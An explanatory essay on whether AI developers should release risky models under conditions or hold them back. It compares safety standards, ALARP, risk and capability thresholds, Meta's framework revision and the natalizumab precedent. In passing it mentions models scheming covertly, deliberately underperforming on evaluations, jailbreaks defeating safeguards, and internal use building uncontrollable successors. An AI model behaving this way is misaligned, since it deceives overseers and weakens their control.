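# Accepting residual AI risk under conditions: limited release, disclosure and outside monitoring compared with not releasing

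## Residual risk, the ways to treat it, and the forms of release

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and add safeguards against the dangers they find. Sometimes a model is still risky after this work, but also very useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help security teams repair their systems, but it can also help criminals break into them, and the developer's filters will stop many criminals but not all. The developer can keep such a model to itself, release it to a few organisations under conditions, or open it to anyone who signs up.

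Most of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from engineers and regulators, who had to make similar ones about aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI companies did.

### What remains after the safeguards

Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is a document for people who draft safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The probability depends on how much exposure there is to the hazard, how often something sets it off, and how well people can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the maker has put its safeguards in place. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with inherent risk, the level before any safeguard.

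Every product carries some residual risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where it adds nothing, because readers are likely to take it as a guarantee against all risk. For example, a "safety helmet" should be called a "protective helmet".

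Acceptance criteria are the standards by which a company or regulator judges whether a risk is acceptable. They should be set before the assessment, because a developer that sets them afterwards can fit them to the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes several kinds. Some are numerical. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Others require the best available technology, or the consent of the people affected. Each kind reflects an ethical view that its users rarely state. A numerical limit tends to favour general welfare, while a consent rule gives more weight to the individual who would bear the harm.

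### Avoid, reduce, share, accept

Risk treatment is the choice of what to do about a risk. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as responses to AI risk. eGA's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*, which follows the standard ISO/IEC 27005, lists the same four options for information security under the names modification, sharing, avoidance and retention.

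Avoiding a risk means stopping the activity that creates it or never starting it. An AI company can avoid the risks of a release by not releasing the model or, earlier, by deciding against a large training run. But withholding a model from the public avoids only the risks of public use. If the company's own staff keep using the model, the risks of internal use remain. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make those decisions than about external releases.

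Reducing a risk means making the harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC's order of priority is to design the hazard out first, then add guards, then give users information. Design comes first because it tends to keep working, whereas guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. In AI, safe design would be filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and a guard would be a classifier that blocks harmful requests. This order is hard to follow in AI. Ziosi and colleagues find some evidence that filtering can leave a model without knowledge of a complex scientific field, but not that it removes simpler tendencies such as toxicity, and they describe a growing reliance on external guards. They also cite a public competition that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

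Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) follow one risk through these steps in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A model learns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove all the material on them. So the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse requests about these weapons. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Some harmful answers may still get through. The training on human feedback can also introduce a small new risk by making the model more inclined to flatter its users.

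Sharing a risk means bringing in another party through a contract, insurance or some other financing. A developer might require a bank that uses its model to answer for the conduct of the bank's employees, or might insure itself against claims. These arrangements shift costs and duties between the parties. The developer's insurance does not help protect a hospital from an attacker who shuts down its computers unless the insurer also makes the developer more careful.

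Accepting a risk means going ahead while knowing what risk remains. ISO's 2009 definition, reproduced in BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, uses the phrase "retaining the risk by informed decision". Under that wording, a developer that never looked for a risk has not accepted it. Someone must also make the decision. Feakins and colleagues use the engineering term "risk owner" for whoever must either accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Their example is a technique that, according to OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, cut a model's scheming (covert pursuit of aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. Whoever deploys the model may have to accept the scheming that remains. In conditional acceptance, the developer goes ahead on stated conditions and stops if they no longer hold.

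The 2009 definition also includes taking or increasing risk to pursue an opportunity, which the list of four leaves out. This fits the release of a new model better than "retaining" does. To gain the benefits of release, the company exposes people outside it to a risk of public misuse that did not exist while the public could not use the model.

### Why the standards disagree about acceptance

In general risk management, acceptance is a full option for treating risk, but it has a much smaller place in safety standards because the two kinds of standard have different purposes. The general standard, ISO 31000 (2018, confirmed in 2023), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, for better or worse. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) presents the standard as guidance on risks that organisations face. A firm can reasonably choose to risk losing its own money rather than pay to prevent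 the loss, so acceptance counts as treatment.

Guide 51 deals with harm to people, property and the environment. Under its procedure, a manufacturer identifies the users, uses and foreseeable misuses, finds the hazards, estimates the risk and, if the risk is not tolerable, reduces it and repeats the process until it is. The manufacturer can accept a risk only once it is tolerable, so the procedure has no step for accepting an intolerable risk and shipping the product anyway. Ziosi and colleagues take the structure of their analysis from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content. They use the term "mitigation" to exclude risk transfer and acceptance, neither of which reduces harm by itself.

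Guide 51 looks like the better fit for a model whose misuse would mostly harm strangers. It lists the demands a product must meet, its suitability for its purpose and its cost effectiveness among the factors that help determine how much risk is tolerable. Benefits therefore count when somebody sets that level, whereas makers of medical devices have a separate benefit-risk test for risks they cannot reduce further. Every acceptance is also temporary, because a risk that was tolerable last year may no longer be once new technology or knowledge makes a cheap improvement possible.

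### As low as reasonably practicable

A rule to reduce risk until it is tolerable doesn't specify how much effort is enough. UK safety regulation sets that level of effort with the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which divides risks into three regions. Nothing can justify risks in the highest region. The operator may accept risks in the lowest region without doing more, and may run those in the middle region only after reducing them as far as is reasonably practicable. Koessler and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, the annual risk of death to a member of the public from one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million, so the middle region spans a factor of a hundred.

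Under the "reasonably practicable" standard in ALARP, an operator can reject a further safeguard only if the effort is grossly disproportionate to the improvement, as Feakins and colleagues explain. Let *C* be the cost of one more safeguard and *B* the value of the harm it would prevent. An ordinary cost-benefit test lets the operator reject the safeguard when *C* > *B*, but ALARP allows this only when *C* > *k* × *B*, where *k* is some factor well above 1. Suppose a new filter would cost a developer $2 million a year and prevent expected harm worth $1 million. The developer could reject the filter under the ordinary test, but would have to install it under ALARP with a *k* of 3, because it costs less than $3 million.

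Radiation protection has had a model with the same structure since 1991. Billarand (2021), in *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51*, presents a version in which exposure above a limit is unacceptable, practitioners reduce exposure below the limit as far as is reasonably achievable, and what remains is the acceptable residual risk. A 2007 update gives a limit of 20 millisieverts a year for people exposed at work and 1 for the public. ISO/IEC note in Guide 51 that an employer can often control risks through training, procedures and compulsory equipment, while nobody may be doing the same in a private home, which could explain such a gap. Limited release of an AI model relies on a similar distinction between vetted organisations and anonymous users.

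Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but they differ in the three-region models. There, the operator may run a tolerable risk for now, on condition that it keeps looking for reasonable ways to lower the risk.

ALARP also has trouble with the most extreme AI risks. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear to be infinite. They offer ALARP as a solution because it lets the risk owner stop once further effort is grossly disproportionate. The inequality above suggests that this does not quite work, because if *B* is infinite, *C* can never exceed *k* × *B* and the owner can never stop. Somebody first has to put a finite value on the worst outcome or cap its probability directly, as the boundary of the top region does.

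### From internal use to open weights

A developer that decides to release a system must also decide how widely to release it. Ziosi and colleagues mention gradual release, gated access and hosted access as strategies, and different levels of risk may call for different ones. The table lists the forms of release from narrowest to widest.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | What it cannot take back |
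|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Change the model, switch it off or delete it | Actions the model has already taken on real systems |
| Selected partners | Named organisations under contract | End a partner's access or tighten the terms | What the partners have learned and made with it |
| Gated service | Users who apply and pass a check | Ban users, update the filters | The same, now spread over many users whom the developer knows less well |
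| General release | Anyone who signs up | Add refusals, withdraw the service | Methods of getting round the safeguards, once users have found and shared them |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the parameters | Publish a newer version | The model itself |

In the first four rows, the developer can keep the model on computers it controls. Ending access then stops further use but doesn't affect output the model has already produced. For example, a list of unrepaired flaws in a hospital's software is just as dangerous after the account that produced it has closed. Theft of the model is a separate danger because it puts the developer in the position described in the last row without the developer having chosen it.

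Releasing open weights is a bigger step than any other form of release because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. The safeguards built into the model may not last either. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers can suppress a harmful ability by "unlearning", a training method meant to remove it, but that adversarial users can restore the ability by training the model a little further. Starting with a few partners therefore has value, because the developer can widen access later but cannot narrow it after releasing the weights.

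OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in stages in 2019. When it announced the model in February, it held back the full version because it feared uses such as fake news articles, impersonation and spam. It published a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Each public stage was an open-weight release, so OpenAI could not withdraw a version once it was published, though it could still decide against publishing the next size.

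### Limited release as a mixture

*ISO 31000 Risk Treatment*, a trade guide from Accendo Reliability, advises that treatments can be combined for a single risk. Limited release is one such combination. Suppose the developer of the flaw-finding model offers it only to forty hospitals and power companies. The developer avoids the risk of serving anonymous users. It reduces the risk from the forty organizations by logging their requests and filtering the worst ones, and it shares some of the duties by contract. It accepts the remaining risk, which might include a dishonest employee at one of the hospitals, a stolen password, or the model doing damage that nobody asked for.

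It is debatable how to classify limits on who can use a model. Feakins and colleagues count them as risk reduction and list them among the ways to make the consequences less severe. The limits seem to affect the likelihood of harm at least as much, since fewer would-be attackers can use the model. For any excluded use, they are a form of risk avoidance.

The label matters less than the evidence that each part needs. The avoided part needs evidence that excluded users cannot get access, and the reduced part needs evidence that the safeguards work against people who have passed the checks. For the accepted part, somebody has to compare the remaining risk with a limit. A developer can have good evidence for the first two parts and none for the third. ISO/IEC also caution that a measure against one risk should not produce another intolerable one, and this applies to all three parts. Excluding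 users could produce such a risk if some of them need the model for defence.

### A dangerous ability and an unacceptable risk

Most limits that AI companies publish are capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has said that stronger safeguards or a halt are required. A risk limit instead states a harm and its highest acceptable probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

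A capability is a property of the model, while the risk also depends on who can reach the model, how many of them mean harm, and how well the safeguards hold. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for neglecting such outside factors. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the risk can change while the capability stays the same. The expected number of successful attacks a year is *a* × *p* × (1 − *c*), where *a* is the number of attempts a year to misuse the model, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds when no safeguard stops it, and *c* is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. With 1,000 attempts and a *p* of 2%, an unguarded model leads to 20 successful attacks a year. If the limit is one a year, the safeguards have to stop 95% of attempts. If limited release cuts the attempts to 100, safeguards on the same model need to stop only half of them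 to meet the same limit.

Campos and colleagues build their framework on a relation of this kind, pairing a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measurable sign of control, such as the success rate of a containment measure. The tolerable risk and the danger score together determine the required level of control. Campos and colleagues hold that a developer that cannot reach this level must stop development until it can.

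Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about basing decisions on risk estimates, because the estimates are still highly unreliable. They propose that companies define limits on risk, use those limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the thresholds, which are easier to test. That is a reasonable compromise as long as companies actually define the limits. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on risk, and early in 2025 Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that stated its risk tolerance explicitly.

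Companies use thresholds in different ways. Ziosi and colleagues read Meta's thresholds in the 2025 safety frameworks as tripwires that could lead to "do not release" or "stop development", and those of Anthropic and OpenAI as ladders, on which each new level of ability required a stronger set of safeguards. They add that companies often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice calls for. A ladder specifies which safeguards a developer should install but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company that releases the model once those safeguards are in place has in practice accepted that risk without stating a limit.

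## The case for not releasing while the risk is above the limit

Some researchers hold that a developer should set a limit on risk in advance and not release a model while its estimated risk is above that limit, however useful the model would be. The developer may release a model whose risk is below the limit, even though some risk remains, and may reconsider a model it held back once better safeguards have reduced the risk. Some company policies include parts of this approach.

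### From irreversible harm to a fixed limit

The argument starts from the size of the possible harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers models that could cause significant physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale, for example by letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon. Society has made most products safer by using them and fixing what went wrong. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) points out that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. The harm was great, but society could bear it because car crashes do not end civilisation, whereas nobody could learn by trial and error from a disaster that did.

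Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. A patient can refuse an operation, but someone who catches an engineered virus on a train had no say in the release of the model that helped make it. A firm that harms a bystander can usually pay damages, but damages cannot compensate people killed in a pandemic, and no AI company could afford to pay the survivors.

Developers also know least about the probability of the worst harms. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, but there is no such record for pandemics started with the help of AI. Tests of the model fill only part of this gap. As Collman and colleagues explain, a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because later users may get more out of it and a capable model may deliberately underperform. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team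 of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A developer that tested only single agents would have underestimated what a team could do. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, since a model that succeeds in a laboratory exercise may fail in a real attack, but a developer can't count on the two kinds of error cancelling out.

A hypothetical example shows how these doubts lead to a fixed limit. Suppose a model would save 50,000 lives in its first year by speeding up medical research, but has a probability *p* of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people that year. The expected deaths are *p* × 100 million, so an ordinary benefit-risk test allows release whenever *p* is below 1 in 2,000. The model passes easily if the developer estimates *p* at 1 in 10,000, which means 10,000 expected deaths. But if that estimate is ten times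 too low, the expected deaths are 100,000, twice the number of lives saved. The test also allows more risk as the promised benefit grows, so a developer that claims its model would save 100,000 lives could release it at a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. A fixed limit of 1 in 100,000 would block release in all these cases.

The weakest step of the argument is the last, which concludes that benefits should count for nothing. Irreversible harm, lack of consent and poor estimates are reasons for caution, but they don't support that conclusion. The view is easiest to defend if society weighs the benefits when it sets the limit, as Guide 51 allows, and the developer is not allowed to weigh them again when a particular model is finished and customers are waiting for it.

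### Where supporters would draw the line

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed that risk assessments should determine whether and how a developer deploys a model. They described outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and thought release with safeguards would be appropriate in many cases. They also wrote that it was not clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and much of the later work tries to draw it.

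A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has gone furthest in arguing for refusing releases. By June 2025, Newman and colleagues thought models were close enough to the companies' own thresholds that "we must learn how to say no to future AI releases". Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a white paper the same five researchers had published that February, sets out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The researchers want companies to set these thresholds together with government, academia and civil society, and to leave adequate safety margins. In the example above, a developer that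 thinks its estimate could be ten times too low would have to lower it to 1 in a million to meet a limit of 1 in 100,000.

The Berkeley recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, toxicity and discrimination. The argument from irreversible harm supports firmer limits on some of these than on others. A company can correct an abusive chatbot after release, and should compensate the people it has hurt, but it can't recall a virus.

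*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) sets two risk thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, which gives the developer time to prepare before it has to stop. The red line marks an intolerable outcome. If a model is in the red zone, its developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately mitigated the risk. The laboratory tested 18 models up to July 2025 and found none in the red zone, so the framework did not require any of them to be suspended. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

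The February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found newer reasoning models significantly better at persuasion than earlier generations. It also reports a countermeasure that reduced the measured shifts in opinion by up to 62%. Support for red lines extends beyond this laboratory. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference reports that leading Chinese and international scientists called for them in a statement known as the Shanghai Consensus.

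A limit has to be public before anyone can hold a company to it. Collman and colleagues, in an essay published with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but giving only their own views, examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Like Campos and colleagues, they found no company that had a plan to quantify its risk estimates, and none that stated how much risk it would accept. They make a partial exception on the second point for OpenAI's framework of December 2023, which permitted deployment only of models rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and further development only of models rated "high" or lower. They count this as a statement of accepted risk, though without numbers, and consider the accepted level far too high. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, likewise noted that there was no consensus on what level of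 risk is acceptable.

Collman and colleagues propose a benefit-risk test rather than a fixed limit. They want a company to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. Under their own estimates the test leads to a halt, because they believe disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence. A developer with a much lower estimate of the risk could use the same test to justify a release. Their demand that companies publish their numbers is useful under either rule, since outsiders could then dispute the estimate.

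They also give the example of a company that withholds a model from the public but might still use it internally to build more powerful successors that nobody can control. Safeguards against misuse by customers would not prevent this. If the fixed limit covers this danger, it has to restrict development and internal use too, as the Shanghai red zone can.

### Meta's change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations"

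Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) contained the clearest instructions to stop of any of these company frameworks. Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026. Both versions rank models by how much they could help bring about a catastrophic scenario, such as a small group making a known biological weapon.

| Level | Meta in February 2025 | Meta in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
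| Critical | "Stop development" if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | "Develop with mitigations" if further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| High | "Do not release" if the model gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling it | "Deploy with mitigations" if deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
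| Moderate or lower | "Release" | "Deploy" |

Meta's labels changed more than its rules did. Even in 2025, "do not release" meant that Meta would restrict a model to a core research team while it worked to reduce the risk to a moderate level. "Stop development" could also be temporary. Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and reassess the model, which could then move down to the high risk level. In effect, Meta could respond when a model exceeded its limit by changing the limit, which setting a limit in advance is supposed to prevent.

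Under the 2026 version, Meta may deploy a high- or critical-risk model only after showing that safeguards have reduced its risk to the moderate level. The new wording also covers more models, because a model "substantially contributes" to a scenario if it is a material factor, whereas it "uniquely enables" one only if the scenario would not happen without it. These changes give some support to the claim in Meta's announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that the new version is "more rigorous".

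However, Meta no longer names stopping as the default at any level. For critical models, the table of thresholds allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The table does not define this phrase, but the accompanying text requires a moderate level or lower. In 2025, Meta said it would weigh benefits against risks for models below the critical level, which made the critical level the closest thing in the framework to a limit that no benefit could override. The 2026 section on thresholds does not include the statement about weighing benefits.

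### The precautionary principle and maximin

People who favour fixed limits often appeal to the precautionary principle. In a well-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk, so an AI developer would have to show that its model is safe enough. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, invoked the principle in calling for international red lines. He argued that very good and very bad outcomes both seemed possible, even in the near future.

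The strong version can rule out every option, because if withholding a model might also lead to serious harm, the developer would have to prove that withholding is safe too. Maximin avoids this deadlock by comparing the worst outcome of each option and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented example, the worst outcome of release is 100 million deaths, and the worst outcome of withholding is 50,000 preventable deaths. Withholding is therefore the maximin choice, and it would be even if the chance of a pandemic were one in a trillion, because the rule doesn't consider probability.

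The maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome, is absurd for everyday choices. The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), agreed that it is not generally suitable. He thought it plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, and added that the feared outcomes have to be realistic.

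Some AI releases come close to meeting these conditions. Nobody has reliable probabilities for an engineered pandemic, and the outcome would be intolerable. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the model. The public loses little by waiting for a slightly better writing assistant that could also provide dangerous information about biology, but a delay would matter a great deal if the model could help to cure a common cancer. The worst outcome of withholding also has to be bearable, and it might not be if hospitals needed the model to defend themselves. Financial scams don't meet the conditions, because banks and police have years of data on them and the losses, though painful, are not catastrophic for society as a whole.

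A fixed limit is less extreme than maximin because it lets a developer release a model when the chance of catastrophe is low enough. As risk estimates become less reliable, the two rules lead to more similar decisions. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, the necessary safety margin is so large that hardly any model with a possible catastrophic use would meet the limit.

### The cost of waiting

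Withholding a model can lead to deaths that its release would have prevented. In the example, if the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is right, release would save 50,000 lives and cause 10,000 deaths in expectation, so the fixed limit results in a net loss of 40,000 lives in the first year. Withholding may also weaken security. Anderljung and colleagues note that finding software flaws automatically could help defenders more than attackers, if defenders repair the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* went further and described open release as essential to American economic growth and national security.

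Supporters of a limit can answer that waiting usually only delays the benefits, while a catastrophe is permanent. If better safeguards take six months, society gets the medical research six months late. But patients who die in the meantime never benefit from it, so this answer shows only that the harm from waiting is bounded.

They can also point out that the benefits are as hard to estimate as the risks. Meta calls measuring the benefits of AI "an imperfect science" and says the value of research aided by its models is extremely difficult to quantify. A company has a commercial reason to overestimate these benefits, and the figure of 50,000 lives may be no more reliable than the figure of 1 in 10,000. This is a good reason to distrust a developer's own benefit-risk calculation, but a weaker reason to ignore benefits that independent researchers have measured.

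The objection about security is harder to answer because it concerns the same kind of harm that the limit is meant to prevent. If attackers will soon have a similar model from another source, withholding this one from defenders could increase the risk of a catastrophic attack. The developer should then compare the total risk with and without the release. If both exceed the limit, neither choice is safe, and supporters of the rule "do not release above the limit" need another way to choose the lesser danger.

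### Whether the limit takes safeguards into account

A second objection is that a ban triggered by a model's ability alone doesn't account for safeguards. The earlier calculation of successful attacks showed that two releases of the same model can carry very different risks. Banning both would block some releases that are safer than products already on the market.

The objection applies to fewer policies than it might seem to. The Berkeley thresholds concern risks that are intolerable unless mitigated, and the Shanghai red zone lasts only until the developer has adequately mitigated the risk. The twelve company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* require the company to add safeguards when a capability threshold is reached. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defends capability thresholds for the same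 reason as Koessler and colleagues, which is that capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

According to Collman and colleagues, protections against jailbreaking (using specially written prompts to get round a model's refusals) tend to fail within days or minutes of public release. A developer that relies on a safeguard to stay below the limit therefore needs evidence that it will withstand determined attackers for as long as people can use the model.

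Meta's current framework shows how much depends on the standard of evidence. For models above the moderate level, Meta requires defensible evidence of reliable refusals before external deployment. Its example criterion uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time in ordinary use and at least 40% of the time against each attack in a typical collection, so it could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the requests made with an attack. Meta says it may raise these figures for more capable models or riskier deployments. Someone who believes in a fixed limit can accept that safeguards count and still ask Meta to show how a 40% rate reduces the risk to a moderate level. If Meta could not show this, that person would conclude that it must not release the model.

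## The case for accepting the risk under conditions

A fixed limit on risk treats a model that would save 50,000 lives the same way as one that would save none. Supporters of conditional acceptance think the benefits should count when a developer decides whether to release a particular model, but that a large benefit isn't enough by itself. The developer should first reduce the risk as far as it can, then release the model only for users and uses where the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and stop if experience shows that the estimate was wrong. The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, contains a detailed rule of this kind.

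### The rule for medical devices

Van Vroonhoven, writing as convener of the working group responsible for the procedure, explains it in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. A manufacturer's senior managers first set a policy on acceptable risk, and the manufacturer writes criteria based on that policy into its plan for the device. For each dangerous situation, it then estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely that harm is. It can calculate the likelihood as *P* = *P*₁ × *P*₂, where *P*₁ is the chance that the situation arises and *P*₂ is the chance that it then causes harm.

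If the risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must reduce it, in the same order of priority as in Guide 51. The manufacturer estimates the risk again after each round. It may ask whether the benefits outweigh the risk only when the risk still fails the criteria and further control is impracticable. If they don't, it can change the device or narrow the intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable groups of patients. If that doesn't help, it must abandon the device.

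Because the benefit test comes last, a manufacturer can't use a large benefit to justify leaving out a practicable safeguard. Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes draft guidance saying the benefit-risk analysis should generally leave out "purely theoretical risks and benefits" and use objective evidence. A manufacturer that passes the benefit test for each risk must still weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one.

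The manufacturer then tells users about any significant remaining risk. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes this disclosure from a safety warning, which a nurse would use to avoid an accident with a radiotherapy machine. From the disclosure, the patient learns that the treatment can redden the skin even when everyone follows the instructions. The patient and doctor can then choose another treatment.

Before the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must also have a system for collecting information about its use. It must reconsider the decision if it finds a new hazard, a known risk is no longer acceptable, the benefits no longer outweigh the risk, or the state of the art has changed.

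### Natalizumab

The drug natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, returned to the US market in a similar way. It treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the brain and nerves. The drug keeps white blood cells out of the brain, which also weakens the brain's defences against the JC virus. At least half of adults carry this virus without symptoms, but in rare cases it causes progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables the patient.

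*Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, by Jones and Katz, is an account from inside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004 after five late-stage studies involving about 4,000 patients. Nobody had seen a case of PML, but only about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more. If one such patient in 1,000 developed PML, a group of 1,100 would still have no cases about a third of the time.

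The first reports of PML came within weeks of the drug's approval. Three patients in clinical trials had developed it, and two of them died. The manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew the drug in February 2005, and the FDA halted the trials. A re-examination of the trial patients found no further cases. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors in the Middle East and North Africa, gives the resulting estimate as 1 case per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8.

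Natalizumab (Tysabri) had large, well-measured benefits. It cut the yearly relapse rate by 68%, according to *Paediatric Multiple Sclerosis*, a review that also covers the adult trials. California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri* reported that in studies it prevented relapses about twice as effectively as the available drugs. In March 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously to bring it back, and in June the FDA did so under conditions.

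The FDA narrowed the drug's use to patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them, and told doctors not to combine it with other drugs that alter the immune system. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published the day the drug returned to the market, also lists what was still unknown: how to predict who would get PML, whether taking natalizumab alone would lower the risk, and whether taking it for longer would raise it.

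Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre had to join a programme called TOUCH. Staff give the patient a guide to the risks and go through a checklist before each infusion. Jones and Katz explain that if the checklist reveals a warning sign, staff withhold the infusion until the prescriber specifically permits it. If the centre doesn't return the checklist, the manufacturer stops supplying the drug for that patient, with some allowances. The prescriber must also renew the authorisation every six months.

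The estimate behind the decision was too low. By May 2013 there had been 359 confirmed cases among about 115,400 people treated worldwide, or roughly 3 per 1,000, which is above the top of the original confidence interval. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) gives a rate of 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024. Longer treatment probably explains much of the difference, since patients in the trials had received about 18 monthly doses on average and the risk rises after two years.

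However, doctors learned from the follow-up which patients were in most danger. The FDA identified longer treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system as risk factors, and researchers later identified a third, having antibodies to the JC virus. Glenn and colleagues report a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for patients without these antibodies, and 1 in 113 for those with high levels after two to four years of treatment. Doctors can therefore avoid nearly all the risk by giving the drug only to patients who test negative and keep testing negative.

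There is less evidence that TOUCH itself prevented infections. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports a rise from 42 cases by March 2010 to 566 by June 2015, but these are worldwide totals, TOUCH covers only the United States, and the number of patients was also growing. Jones and Katz end their summary of the programme with the question "Does it really help?" Avasarala, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, complain that TOUCH asked doctors for each patient's antibody status but did not require the test, so some doctors never ordered it. They add that outside researchers had no database of the confirmed cases to study. The programme had helped to show who was at risk, but the most useful test was still not a condition of treatment.

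Glenn and colleagues report that ocrelizumab, a newer drug, has benefits similar to natalizumab's and a PML risk orders of magnitude lower. They still see a place for natalizumab, but a doctor now needs a better reason to prescribe it than one did in 2006.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

A patient who takes natalizumab gets both the benefit and the risk, and can refuse the drug after reading about it. Bystanders to an AI model have no such choice, and a hospital that uses the model cannot consent on their behalf.

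A risk to bystanders can sometimes be acceptable. The UK allows nuclear plants within limits, even though the people who live nearby haven't individually consented. But the standard for imposed risks is stricter than for risks people choose. Two of the first three patients with PML died, so the original estimate implies about 4 deaths a year for every 10,000 patients, four times the level at which UK nuclear regulators call a risk to a member of the public unacceptable. A patient can reasonably choose a risk that a power company should not be allowed to impose on its neighbours, and most of the risk from a dangerous AI model is imposed on people who haven't chosen it.

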